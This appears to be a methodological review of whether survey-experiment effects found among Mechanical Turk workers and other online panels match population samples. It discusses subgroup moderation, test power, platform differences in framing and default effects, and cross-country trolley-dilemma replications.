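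Fifteen of the 16 slopes were below 1, which would suggest larger effects among workers, but the slopes are not independent, because the same people appear in those for age, gender, party and so on. All but one of the intervals included 1. In Coppock's own 12 studies, however, the median effect among workers was smaller than the original one. The two measures can differ because a slope depends mostly on the largest and most precise effects, while a median counts every effect equally. Neither result is good evidence that one kind of sample generally produces larger effects.

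The 95 percent interval for the slope among conservatives narrowly excluded 1. Coppock and colleagues note that this fits a common belief that conservatives on Mechanical Turk are unusual, which Clifford, Jewell and Waggoner had challenged. The result adds little support for that belief, because liberals had an even lower slope, with a wider interval, and about one 95 percent interval in 20 misses the true value by chance.

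### Comparing subgroups within a single experiment

The slopes above cannot show whether people respond alike. Suppose one treatment raises everybody's answers by half a standard deviation and another lowers them by the same amount. The points for women and the points for men will each lie on a rising line simply because the two treatments have different average effects. A good match for each subgroup across experiments could therefore reflect only the match between average effects.

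Coppock and colleagues then compared subgroups within each experiment, plotting each subgroup's estimated effect in one sample against its estimated effect in the other. If liberals respond more strongly than conservatives to a treatment in both samples, their point will be above and to the right of the conservatives' point. If everyone responds alike, the subgroup estimates differ only by chance, and a large estimate in one sample does not predict a large one in the other.

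In most experiments, the subgroup effects in one sample did not predict those in the other. The table shows some of the effects in Hopkins and Mummolo's (2017) experiment on political framing, one of the larger studies, with standard errors in brackets.

| Subgroup | Population sample | Mechanical Turk workers |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 39 | −0.19 (0.08) | −0.18 (0.05) |
| Aged 40 to 59 | −0.16 (0.07) | −0.25 (0.07) |
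| Aged 60 or over | −0.14 (0.08) | −0.36 (0.15) |
| Less than college | −0.21 (0.05) | −0.16 (0.05) |
| College | 0.01 (0.10) | −0.27 (0.06) |
| Graduate school | −0.14 (0.13) | −0.27 (0.10) |

The effect shrank slightly with age in the population sample and grew with age among the workers. College graduates responded least in the population sample, but among the workers they responded more than people without a degree. Each subgroup estimate is within two standard errors of its sample's average effect, which was about −0.16 in the population sample and −0.22 among the workers. A researcher with only one of the samples might therefore have built a theory about age or education on differences that could be noise.

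Across the 27 experiments, 17 of the within-experiment slopes were positive and 10 were negative, a split that could easily arise by chance. Five had confidence intervals entirely above zero and four had intervals entirely below it. Some slopes were implausibly steep, such as −57.93 for an experiment on job applications, with an interval from about −363 to 248. When subgroup effects barely vary except by chance, the points show no clear pattern and the fitted line can have almost any slope.

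Coppock and colleagues also tested whether people's traits changed the effects by the same amount in both samples. They compared a statistical model that assumes this with one that lets the amounts differ. The second model fitted significantly better in only two of the 27 experiments, and chance alone would produce one or two. This result does not by itself show that everyone responds alike, since responses could vary with traits in the same way in both samples. But because subgroup effects also clustered around the average, the researchers preferred that simpler explanation.

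### Experiments in which people did respond differently

Bergan's (2012) experiment on party labels is a clear exception. Liberals and conservatives moved in opposite directions in both samples, according to the estimates in Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix's (2018) *Supplementary Appendix*.

| Subgroup | Population sample | Mechanical Turk workers |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.44 (0.21) | 0.50 (0.10) |
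| Moderates | −0.01 (0.18) | 0.25 (0.17) |
| Conservatives | −0.72 (0.22) | −0.48 (0.18) |

Liberals made up 57 percent of the workers but only 29 percent of the population sample. Weighting the effects for liberals, moderates and conservatives by their shares of each sample gives an average of about 0.25 for the workers and −0.15 for the population sample, so a researcher who looked only at the workers' average could have got the direction wrong. If the workers had had the same ideological mix as the population sample, their average effect would have been about 0.05, halving the gap of 0.40 between the samples.

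This experiment also shows that the within-experiment comparison can detect a real pattern, since its slope was 0.75, with an interval from 0.37 to 1.12. If strong moderators were common, more of the experiments should have produced similar results.

An experiment on political equality gives a less consistent result. Among crowdworkers, the treatment moved conservatives by −0.98 and liberals by −0.34, a difference of nearly four standard errors. In the population sample, the effects were −0.87 and −0.71, a difference that chance could easily explain. Ideology may have mattered less among the public, or the population sample, which was smaller, may not have shown how much it mattered.

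### How large a difference the subgroups could miss

Many of the subgroups were tiny. Only six workers aged 60 or over took part in an experiment on how hospitals disclose medical errors, and the estimated effect among them was −1.55, with an interval from −4.75 to 1.66. The population sample in an experiment on job applications included five Independents. Estimates from so few people provide almost no evidence about whether age or party changes the response.

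Even the larger subgroups were often too small to show whether effects differed between them. In an experiment on emergency warnings, the population sample had 205 men and 195 women, and the effects had standard errors of 0.17 and 0.16. A difference between men and women would have had to reach about 0.46 standard deviations to be significant. The persuasive messages in Coppock's studies typically moved opinion by about 0.2. If a treatment moved women by 0.4 and men by nothing, for an average of 0.2, a sample like this would detect the difference only about 40 percent of the time. The 1,345 crowdworkers in the same experiment gave more precise estimates, with differences above about 0.21 reaching significance.

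Coppock and colleagues acknowledge that larger samples would reveal differences between the two samples in how responses vary, but they argue that differences that take such large samples to find cannot be large. This is convincing for a difference as dramatic as the one in the party label experiment. But a difference of 0.3 between men and women, which is larger than the typical average effect, would usually have gone undetected in the population sample of the emergency warnings experiment. Some of the larger samples could exclude a difference of that size. In an experiment on free trade, for example, the effect was 0.21 among male workers and 0.30 among female workers, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.05. The evidence for similar responses is therefore much stronger for some experiments than for others.

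The traits were also coarse. "Nonwhite" combines Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans, so opposite effects in these groups could cancel out. The six traits did not include religion, on which crowdworkers differ greatly from the public, or experience with surveys. Coppock and colleagues found so little variation by the traits they measured that they doubt unmeasured traits matter much. That is a reasonable guess for a message about trade policy, but a weaker one for a treatment that refers to God or the Bible, because religion is an obvious possible moderator there and ideology only partly captures it.

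### Looking for uneven responses without choosing subgroups

*Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* reports a test that does not require researchers to guess which traits change a treatment's effect. If a treatment raises everyone's answer by the same amount, the treated group's answers should have the same spread and shape as the control group's, only higher. If it moves some people a lot and others very little, the shape will usually change.

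To test whether the effect varied between people, Coppock subtracted each condition's average from its answers and measured the largest gap between the two resulting distributions. To see how large a gap chance would produce, Coppock assumed that the effect was the same for everyone, filled in the answer each person would then have given in the other condition, and simulated randomly reassigning people to conditions many times. Coppock repeated this for every plausible size of the constant effect and kept the result that gave the weakest evidence of variation.

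The article reports evidence that responses to treatment varied within the sample in 1 of 40 comparisons in the original population samples, 8 of 40 on Mechanical Turk and none of 10 in the new population samples. The *Errata* correct the last count to 1 of 10 and note that two entries in the published table were swapped, which raises the first count to 2 of 40. Only the free trade experiment showed significant variation for the same treatment in both kinds of sample.

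These low counts mean little if the test would often miss variation that exists. Coppock estimated how often it would detect variation by simulating experiments with 500 people per condition, the usual size of the Mechanical Turk studies. Variation here is the standard deviation of individual effects. For example, if half of the people move by 0.4 and the other half do not move, the average effect is 0.2 and so is the standard deviation.

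| Standard deviation of individual effects | Power in the article | Corrected power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 0.8 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | about 0.6 | 0.15 |

With the corrected figures, the test misses variation of 0.2 about 40% of the time and variation of 0.1 more than 80% of the time. It would usually have missed such variation even more often in the original population samples, because most of them were smaller than the Mechanical Turk samples.

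The simulation also assumed a kind of variation that is easy to detect. The treatment raised answers most among people who would have given the highest answers without it, so the answers became more spread out. With a standard deviation of 0.2 in individual effects, the standard deviation of the answers rose from 1 to 1.2. If the effects had been unrelated to what people would have answered without the treatment, it would have risen only to about 1.02, and the variation would have been much harder to detect.

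According to the *Errata*, neither correction changes the article's conclusion. The tests found uneven responses in only a small minority of comparisons. But Coppock's argument for constant effects relied on the tests being "relatively well powered", and the correction to their power weakens that argument. If effects were constant in all 40 Mechanical Turk comparisons, about two results should have been significant. If individual effects had a standard deviation of 0.1 in every comparison, the corrected power implies about six significant results, and if the standard deviation were 0.2, about 24. The actual count was eight, which fits modest variation in most of the experiments at least as well as no variation in any. With an average effect of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, most people would move by between 0 and 0.4, so a crowdworker sample would usually show the right direction but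 could give the wrong size.

### Evidence from other experiments

A larger study addresses the problem of small subgroups, at least for political persuasion. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The effects were small on average and small whatever the viewer's party, which is evidence against the common explanation that averages are small because persuasion works well only on certain people.

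In *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) compared how much effects vary with the participants, the study design and the method of analysis. Across 70 replication projects in which several laboratories had run the same study, results varied relatively little from one group of participants to another. Design and analysis made much more difference. They advise caution because the studies were few and the estimates uncertain. In *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025) object that such a comparison can find much variation between populations only if the populations are varied. The same objection applies to the 27 pairs, in which both samples consisted of US residents who answered surveys online.

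Coppock and colleagues also conclude that researchers should be more suspicious of published claims that a treatment works better on some groups than on others. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2025), a review with examples from education research, reports that many such findings have proved false, exaggerated or impossible to replicate. A researcher who checks 16 subgroups has a good chance of finding at least one that seems to differ, even if everyone responds alike. So a single surprising subgroup in a crowdworker sample is poor evidence that the platform has distorted an effect.

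The 27 experiments mostly tested how information or arguments change social and political attitudes. They did not include conjoint or list experiments. In conjoint experiments, people choose between options whose features vary at random. In list experiments, people report only how many statements on a list apply to them, so they don't have to admit to a sensitive one directly. Other researchers have found much larger differences between people in some choice tasks. Coppock and colleagues warn against concluding that any convenience sample is suitable for any treatment.

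## Experiments whose effects differed between samples

A few effects in the large paired replications were much larger in one sample than in the other, or significant in only one. Some of these differences have a likely cause, such as a trait that is rare among crowdworkers or answers already close to the end of the scale. Other researchers compared online platforms with each other and found larger differences, which they linked to how carefully participants read and how familiar they were with the task.

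### Thinking about God before abortion

In a TESS experiment by Converse and Epley, people rated their own view of abortion and God's view of it, from 1 (completely pro-choice) to 7 (completely pro-life). The order of the two questions was random. In the TESS sample, people who rated God's view first expressed more opposition to abortion themselves. When Mullinix and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mechanical Turk, the effect was small and not significant.

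| Average opposition to abortion | Own view first | God's view first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population sample | 3.57 | 4.24 | 0.67 |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 2.64 | 2.80 | 0.16 |
| The same workers, weighted | 3.06 | 3.12 | 0.06 |

The obvious explanation is that religion moderates the effect and many crowdworkers are not religious. The weighted results fit this explanation. Weighting for sex, age, race, education and region, but not religion, closed almost half of the gap in average answers among people who gave their own view first (0.42 out of 0.93). But it moved the effect further from the population figure, which can happen when weights leave out the moderator.

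This experiment alone is weak evidence of a real difference, though. The gap between the two effects was 0.51 with a standard error of 0.29, so it could be due to chance. The experiment was also one of 20, and the largest gaps among that many tend to be partly due to chance.

A second test is therefore valuable. Chandler and colleagues chose this experiment because it had failed on Mechanical Turk, and expected it to work on Prime Panels, where far more people believe in God. They report an effect of 0.57 on Prime Panels (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 1.14) and 0.06 on Mechanical Turk (−0.34 to 0.46). The effect also appeared among Prime Panels respondents who had failed the vocabulary test at the start of the survey, so careless reading is unlikely to explain its absence on Mechanical Turk.

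The figure of 0.57 may be the difference between the effects on Prime Panels and Mechanical Turk, rather than the effect on Prime Panels itself. Its confidence interval is wider than the one for Mechanical Turk, although Prime Panels supplied more people (534 against 446). That would be odd for the effect in a single sample but is expected for a difference between two. If 0.57 is the difference, the effect on Prime Panels was about 0.63, and the difference is just large enough to be significant. If 0.57 is the effect itself, the difference is 0.51 and is not significant. Either way, the effect on Prime Panels was close to the 0.67 in the population sample, and the gap from Mechanical Turk was about as large as the one Mullinix and colleagues had found. Two similar gaps, one of them predicted in advance, are much better evidence that the effect differs between samples than one gap would be.

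Religion may still not explain the whole gap. Suppose the question about God changes only believers' answers, and changes them equally on both platforms. Believers in God made up 80.0 percent of the Prime Panels respondents and 58.5 percent of the workers, so an effect of about 0.6 on Prime Panels would imply an effect of 0.6 × 58.5/80.0 = 0.44 among the workers. If the question instead changes only the answers of people who call religion very important or the center of their life (42.4 percent of the Prime Panels respondents and 24.4 percent of the workers), the expected effect among the workers is 0.35.

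Both predictions are well above the observed effects of 0.06 and 0.16, but they fall inside the confidence interval for the workers, so chance could account for the remaining difference. Religious people who join Mechanical Turk may also be less devout than religious people elsewhere. Or the scale may have hidden some of the effect, since many workers probably gave the most pro-choice answer available. Comparing the effect among believers and non-believers within each sample would be a more direct test than comparing whole samples.

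### Answers already close to the end of the scale

In the rally experiment, the free-speech argument raised tolerance in every sample except the one that Mullinix and colleagues recruited from voters leaving polling places.

| Average support for allowing the rally | Plain description | Free-speech argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population sample | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| University staff | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
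| Students | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Voters leaving the polls | 0.63 | 0.60 | −0.03 |

Mullinix and colleagues attribute the voters' result to a ceiling effect, meaning that their answers had little room to rise. A ceiling can explain why the effect was smaller among voters, but probably not why there was none. The voters did start out more tolerant than anyone else, but their average of 0.63 was still 0.37 below the maximum, and the students who read the argument averaged 0.69. In the population sample, the argument raised the average by 0.15, about 27 percent of the 0.56 between the starting average and the top of the scale. The same proportion would have raised the voters' average by 0.10, which is clearly higher than the observed effect of −0.03 (standard error 0.03).

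The voters' views also did not move in response to the argument against the DREAM Act. Their support averaged about 0.83 whether or not they had read the argument, while support in the population sample fell from 0.67 to 0.50. A ceiling is an even less convincing explanation here, because an opposing argument would lower support, and the voters' support had plenty of room to fall. The voters came from two university towns and may have held firmer views on these two issues than most people. The setting also differed, since they answered on paper on the day of a presidential election.

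An experiment on political equality fits the ceiling explanation better. People rated their support for political equality from 1 (strongly support) to 5 (strongly oppose). Some first read a definition of political equality as ensuring that every citizen can vote and take part in politics. The definition lowered the average answer from 2.59 to 1.91 in the population sample and from 2.02 to 1.62 among Mechanical Turk workers. The effect was 0.29 smaller among the workers (standard error 0.11), a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. But the workers started much closer to 1, the end of the scale. The definition closed a similar share of the remaining distance in both samples, 43 percent in the population sample and 39 percent among the workers.

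Chandler and colleagues repeated this experiment too. They expected a smaller effect on Mechanical Turk than on Prime Panels because the Mechanical Turk workers were younger and more liberal. But the two samples supported political equality about equally, and the effect of the definition did not differ significantly between them. This is consistent with the earlier difference having come from where people started on the scale, since samples with similar starting points should then show similar effects.

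### Krupnikov and Levine's comparison and its correction

Before the large replication projects, Krupnikov and Levine (2014) reached a much less favourable conclusion about Mechanical Turk in *Cross-Sample Comparisons and External Validity*. They ran four sets of experiments on students, Mechanical Turk workers and a diverse national sample of adults from YouGov. Once they allowed for the moderators they expected to matter, the students and the national sample responded as the theories predicted, but the Mechanical Turk workers did not.

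Five years later, Krupnikov and Levine (2019) reported in a corrigendum that Coppock had found an error in the program they had used to compare the samples. They redid all 27 comparisons and concluded that they had "less evidence" than before that the effects differed between samples. Their results within each sample hardly changed. The workers still did not respond as predicted in the more demanding experiments, such as one that asked them to read a news article. In that experiment, Republicans and Independents on Mechanical Turk responded differently from each other, which the theory had not predicted.

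These two conclusions are compatible because an effect can be statistically significant in only one sample even when the two estimates do not differ significantly. For example, effects of 0.25 and 0.10, each with a standard error of 0.10, fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold, but the difference of 0.15 is only about as large as its own standard error. Most of the results that were significant in only one sample in Mullinix and colleagues' replications likewise did not differ significantly in size. The corrected study therefore shows that a researcher who used only Mechanical Turk would have drawn some different conclusions about the theories, but it is weaker evidence that the workers responded differently from other people.

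Coppock calculated a correlation of 0.41 from Krupnikov and Levine's experiments, much lower than the 0.85 in Coppock's own replications. The lower figure may reflect real differences between the samples, a narrow range of average effects, or both. A treatment that moves one group and leaves others unmoved, or moves them the other way, often has an average effect close to zero. The average effects of such treatments therefore vary little, and chance error lowers the correlation more when they do. For example, if the true effects are identical in two samples and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, true effects with a standard deviation of 0.3 give an expected correlation of about 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.9. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives only 0.5.

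### Attention, ability and experience

The largest differences come from a comparison of platforms. Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2024), in *Exposing Omitted Moderators*, gave the same tasks to ten online panels and a group of students in a laboratory. They tested more than 11,000 people across five studies. In the first study, which had 6,438 participants, two well-known effects varied greatly between panels. One was the default effect, the tendency to keep whichever option applies unless you change it, which they tested with a question about organ donation. The other was the framing effect in the disease problem. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

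| | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Default effect | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Framing effect | 0.31 | 0.96 |

The default effect was more than twice as large on Mechanical Turk as on Prolific, while the framing effect was about three times as large on Prolific. Neither platform had larger effects on both tasks, so the differences can't be explained simply by one platform having better participants. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 1,057 new people. In the first study, the pattern also remained when they excluded respondents who had failed attention checks.

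They proposed four moderators to explain the differences:

- Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through a new problem. They measured it at first with number problems and with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and later with pattern and rotation puzzles.
- Attentiveness is how much care a person takes over a particular task. They measured it by how long people took to respond.
- Crystallized intelligence is accumulated knowledge. Education served as the measure at first, and a vocabulary test replaced it in the later studies.
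- Experience is familiarity with a particular task. They asked people whether they had seen the questions before.

Two of these moderators, attentiveness and prior experience with a task, largely explain the reversal. Attentive people showed smaller default effects and larger framing effects, while people who had seen a task before showed the opposite. Mechanical Turk workers were less attentive and much more experienced than the average participant, and both differences increased their default effect and reduced their framing effect. Prolific users were more attentive than average and had about average experience.

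The results for attention make sense given how the tasks work. Someone who clicks through a page without reading it leaves the default in place, so carelessness makes a default look more powerful. The disease problem works only on people who notice whether it describes lives saved or deaths, so carelessness makes its effect look smaller. In an experiment that tests a persuasive text, careless respondents would also shrink the effect.

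The four moderators explained differences between the panels in average answers better than differences in treatment effects. In the first study, adding them to the statistical model reduced the differences in average answers by 58 percent, but the differences in treatment effects by only 29 percent. The overall variation in effects fell by 18 percent. Much of the difference in effects between the panels in that study therefore remains unexplained. In the last two studies, which used better tests, the reductions were 68 and 80 percent, but those figures combine differences in answers with differences in effects.

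The researchers did not assign anyone to be attentive or experienced. People who answer slowly may differ from fast respondents in many other ways, and some may be slow because the problem seems hard to them. Still, the four moderators explained more of the variation in answers than age, gender and education did, and more than a short personality test did. Researchers who repeat this kind of experiment with a sample matched to the census on demographic traits may therefore be adjusting for the wrong things.

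In another of the five studies, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues gave the trolley problem to people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. The results differed significantly between the two platforms, but the article's main text does not give the size or direction of the difference. The moderators accounted for 63 percent of the variance between the panels across all the tasks in that study. Chandler and colleagues found an effect about 10 points smaller on Mechanical Turk than on Prime Panels, which gives some idea of the possible size. But Prolific is a different service, so its difference from Mechanical Turk might have gone the other way.

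A later comparison of platforms, *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* (2025), also found a larger framing effect on Prolific, though the usual pattern appeared on every platform. The effect, measured by Cramér's V (0 means no relationship between wording and choice, and 1 means a perfect one), was 0.505 on Prolific, 0.355 on Mechanical Turk and 0.236 among respondents recruited through Qualtrics, a survey company. Strict rules for excluding careless respondents left the gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk almost unchanged.

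### How these results fit with the paired replications

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as a match. The panels in Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues' first study averaged about 585 people each. At that size, even the smallest of the four effects in the table, 0.29, would be more than three standard errors from zero. All four effects would be significant and in the expected direction, so both treatments would count as matches by the usual standard in the paired replications. Researchers who compared the order of the effects would have found a mismatch, because defaults had the larger effect on Mechanical Turk and framing had the larger effect on Prolific. In the paired replications, by contrast, treatments with larger effects in one sample usually had larger effects in the other.

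The type of task probably matters too. Most of the paired replications tested whether an argument or a piece of information changed people's opinions on a political or social issue, which only requires people to read the text and have an opinion. Responses to defaults, number problems and moral dilemmas depend more on effort, ability or whether the person recognises the task. But this explanation is incomplete, because the disease problem, which tests the framing effect, produced similar results on Mechanical Turk and in a population sample in the early replications.

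Familiarity explains the differences between samples better for some tasks than for others. Mullinix and colleagues cite data from 2011 to 2013 in which the median crowdworker reported having taken part in 300 academic studies, 20 of them in the previous week. Workers like these took part in the paired replications, and their results still mostly matched the public's, so general experience with surveys seems to affect the results little. But many workers had probably seen the classic tasks before, while few could have seen the TESS experiments, most of which were obscure.

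In Chandler and colleagues' data, the effect of the trolley problem, which most of the workers had seen before, differed between Mechanical Turk and Prime Panels. Only about 6 percent of the workers had seen a task about the height of Mount Everest, in which people give higher estimates if they are first asked whether the mountain is higher than 45,000 feet instead of 2,000. The effect of this less familiar task was similar in both samples.

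The disease problem fits this pattern less well. A quarter of the workers had seen it before, compared with 7 percent of the Prime Panels respondents, but the framing effect was slightly larger among the workers (33 points against 27). Chandler and colleagues found no sign that previous exposure weakened the effect, which seems to contradict Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues. But Chandler's estimate was imprecise enough to be compatible with previous exposure halving the effect, measured in odds, so the two studies may not disagree.

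Two large mismatches in the paired replications remain unexplained. In the home foreclosure experiment, the treatment moved the crowdworkers about twice as far as the population sample. In an experiment on international law and countries' reputations, the treatment moved the crowdworkers by 1.17 points and the population sample by 0.67. In both experiments, the two samples started from similar averages, and demographic weighting made the gap slightly or substantially larger. Crowdworkers did better on comprehension questions, so they may have read the treatments more carefully, which could explain their larger effects. But if that were the main reason, they should also have shown larger effects in most of the other experiments, and they did not.

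The date of data collection is another possible reason for the conflict, because Mechanical Turk's workforce changed after the large paired replications. The framing effect did not decline steadily over time, however. If choices are split about evenly, an effect of 0.31 standard deviations corresponds to a difference of roughly 15 percentage points, less than half of the 36 to 38 points in two of the 2010 samples, but the Cramér's V of 0.355 in the 2025 comparison corresponds to roughly 35 points. Results from Mechanical Turk evidently varied a good deal between studies, perhaps because researchers set different requirements for workers or used different wording. A single comparison between two platforms may therefore reflect the particular samples as much as the platforms.

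Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues compared panels with each other and with earlier published estimates, not with a probability sample. Two of their panels were samples that Prolific labels as nationally representative, but those also consist of volunteers. The framing effects on Prolific and Mechanical Turk differed by 0.65, so at least one of them must differ from the effect in the general public, but we cannot determine from this gap which one does, or whether both do.

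Yeager and colleagues (2019), in *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics*, tested seven highly cited effects on randomly selected samples of US adults, the more relevant benchmark. Two effects concerned how other people influence opinions, and five concerned mental shortcuts in judgment. The effects generally appeared, but they were weaker than in earlier research, which had relied mainly on undergraduates. The study is therefore better evidence about students than about crowdworkers. Published estimates also tend to be exaggerated, so the effects could look weaker in any careful replication, even among students.

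In Kam and Simas's framing experiment on KnowledgePanel, the wording shifted the public's choices by about 40 percentage points. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues found an effect of 0.96 on Prolific, which corresponds to roughly 43 points, compared with 15 points in their Mechanical Turk sample. Their Prolific result was therefore much closer to the public's. The comparison is rough, though, because Kam and Simas used a modified version of the problem more than a decade earlier. When Berinsky and colleagues gave that version to Mechanical Turk workers in 2010, they found an effect of about 44 points.

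## Moral dilemma experiments repeated across countries

Psychologists have repeated moral dilemma experiments in dozens of countries, mostly on students and online volunteers. The main effects nearly always went in the same direction, but approval levels and the size of some effects differed widely between countries. Most of this research uses the trolley problem. Mechanical Turk workers and Prime Panels respondents gave somewhat different answers to it.

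### The switch, loop and footbridge dilemmas

The philosopher Philippa Foot described a runaway trolley in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later added the version with a footbridge. In the switch dilemma, someone flips a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track, and in the footbridge dilemma, someone pushes a large man off a bridge to stop it. Both actions kill one person to save five, but far more people approve of flipping the switch.

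Psychologists usually explain the contrast by intention and personal force. The man on the footbridge has to be hit because his body stops the trolley, whereas diverting the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty. The doctrine of double effect holds that causing harm as a side effect of doing good can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means is not. Pushing the man also takes physical effort directed at him, unlike flipping a switch.

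The loop dilemma separates these two features. The side track curves back towards the five people, so the trolley would still hit them if the one person did not stop it. The death is a means of saving the five, but nobody has to push anyone. Approval is usually lower than in the switch dilemma and higher than in the footbridge dilemma.

### Seven moral effects in about 60 samples each

For *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein, Vianello and colleagues repeated 28 published effects with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. They divided the experiments into two half-hour sessions, so about half of the samples took part in each experiment. Seven of the effects concern moral judgment. Two came from trolley problems:

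- In one pair of stories, people judged either diverting a train or pushing a man in front of it.
- In the other pair, the train went onto a loop in both stories. It was stopped either by a man's body or by a heavy object behind him, which made his death a side effect.

The other five were:

- **Side effects.** Someone goes ahead with a plan, knowing that it will have a side effect but not caring about it. People rated a harmful side effect as much more intentional than a helpful one (5.34 against 2.17 on a seven-point scale).
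- **Responsibility.** A man knocks over a tray of glasses and hurts a baby, or a baby does so and hurts a man. People held the man more responsible than the baby (5.41 against 3.77 out of 7).
- **Political differences.** People on the right consider group loyalty, authority and purity more relevant to right and wrong than people on the left do. This is a contrast between groups, not a treatment effect.
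- **Cleansing.** In the original study of 27 people, those who copied out a story about sabotaging a coworker then found cleaning products more desirable than those who copied a story about helping one.
- **Disgust.** In the original study of 44 people, those who were easily disgusted were more likely to think that a director had intentionally encouraged gay kissing. There was no such link for kissing in general.

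The table gives the effects in standard deviations, except for disgust, which is given as a difference between two correlations. I² estimates the share of the variation in results across samples that goes beyond chance. Tau is the estimated standard deviation of the true effect across samples.

| Effect | Original | Replication | Tau | I² | Samples with a significant effect in the expected direction |
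|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting or pushing | 2.50 | 1.35 | 0.10 | 54% | 100% |
| Two loop stories | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 12% | 18% |
| Side effects | 1.45 | 1.75 | 0.14 | 93% | 95% |
| Responsibility | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 73% | 95% |
| Political differences | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 64% | 25% |
| Cleansing | 1.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 22% | 6% |
| Disgust | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 3% | 3% |

The first five effects replicated. Overall, 71 percent of people approved of diverting the train and 17 percent of pushing the man, and the difference was significant in every sample. In the loop stories, 64 percent approved when the death was a side effect and 53 percent when it was a means. Few individual samples showed this difference clearly, which would be expected even if the effect were the same in all of them. With about 130 people, the average sample size for this experiment, an 11-point difference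 would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time.

More than half of the participants already knew this kind of dilemma. The difference between diverting and pushing was 1.20 standard deviations among them and 1.47 among the rest. Familiarity may therefore have reduced the effect, as it apparently did in Chandler and colleagues' study of Mechanical Turk workers. Familiarity made almost no difference to the results for the loop stories.

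Klein and colleagues also compared samples from countries that were more Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic with samples from countries that were less so. Of the seven moral effects, only the side-effect result differed significantly in size between the two groups after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. None of the five effects that replicated differed clearly between laboratory and online participants.

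### The dispute over variation between samples

Klein and colleagues concluded that the size of an effect depended more on which effect they studied than on the sample or setting. In their statistical model, the choice of effect accounted for 78 percent of the variation in results and the choice of sample for 0.4 percent.

Goldberg and van der Linden (2020), in *The Importance of Heterogeneity in Large-Scale Replications*, object that this conclusion understates important differences between samples. They count 12 of the 28 effects as having medium or high I², although the original article reports 10 at 50 percent or above. They also point out that every site used nearly identical materials. Results should vary even more across ordinary studies of the same question, because those studies also differ in their methods.

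The 0.4 percent figure is weaker evidence of uniformity than it seems, because it measures only whether some samples tend to show larger effects across all the experiments. If a sample has an unusually large effect in one experiment and an unusually small one in another, the two largely cancel out. Prolific and Mechanical Turk differed in this way on defaults and framing, and a model of this kind would have attributed little of that difference to the platform.

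The tau values also make the variation look smaller than it is. Klein and colleagues describe values near 0.10 as slight variation, but these values appear to be in units of correlation, while the effects beside them are in standard deviations. In the side-effect experiment, each sample had about 135 people, so chance alone would give each estimate a standard error of about 0.2 standard deviations. If 93 percent of the variation is real, the true effects must vary by about √(0.93/0.07) × 0.2 ≈ 0.7 standard deviations, five times the published 0.14. With an average effect of 1.75, many samples would then have true effects as small as 1.0 or as large as 2.5. People everywhere might still judge the harmful side effect more intentional, but a researcher could not assume that the effect would be the same size in a new sample.

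Some of the zeros are probably due to rounding. For an experiment on how people infer a writer's opinions, the article gives a tau of 0.00 and an I² of 65 percent, which cannot both be exact. Nearly all the published tau values are square roots of round numbers such as 0.01 and 0.02, so the researchers probably rounded the variance before taking its square root. If so, the unrounded value behind a tau of 0.00 could be anything up to about 0.07.

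Other parts of the objection are less convincing. Goldberg and van der Linden note that the same effect sometimes had opposite signs in different samples. This would often happen by chance with small effects. If the true effect is 0.25 everywhere, about one in ten samples of 100 people will give an estimate below zero. They also suggest that differences between samples may explain why some effects failed to replicate, but the original article reports significant variation for only one of the effects that were near zero overall. If the cleansing effect existed in some countries and not in others, its results should have varied more than they did.

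In an experiment described by Goldberg and van der Linden, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) gave the same message about climate change to people recruited from Mechanical Turk, Prime Panels and Facebook. The effect ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 standard deviations in one design and from about zero to 0.54 in another. They thought better-educated, more liberal and better-informed participants had less room to increase their answers, which were already high. All three groups were volunteers, so the experiment did not measure the effect on the public.

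### The same order of approval in 42 countries

The largest comparison of trolley dilemmas is *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). It uses answers from about 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars that also offered the classic dilemmas. Between June 2017 and March 2019, these visitors saw the switch, loop and footbridge dilemmas in random order, with pictures and text in one of ten languages. For each dilemma, they chose what a man in blue should do. The researchers included only people who answered all three dilemmas, and only countries with at least 200 such people.

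In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice one person in the switch dilemma (81 percent on average across countries), less willing in the loop dilemma (72 percent) and least willing in the footbridge dilemma (51 percent). Earlier results from *Many Labs 2* were less uniform. Awad and colleagues report that, of the 19 countries with suitable data, approval was significantly higher for the switch than for the loop in 11, and higher but not significantly so in six. The other two showed a small difference in the opposite direction, probably by chance, since they typically had only 39 people per dilemma.

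Countries differed much more in how many people approved of sacrificing one person. The United States was among the Western countries most willing to do so, while China and Japan were among the least willing in Asia. Comparing the United States with China therefore exaggerates the difference between East and West. Asian countries also differed a great deal from one another. Averaged over the three dilemmas, approval was highest in Vietnam and lowest in China. In Europe, it was highest in Czechia and lowest in Belarus.

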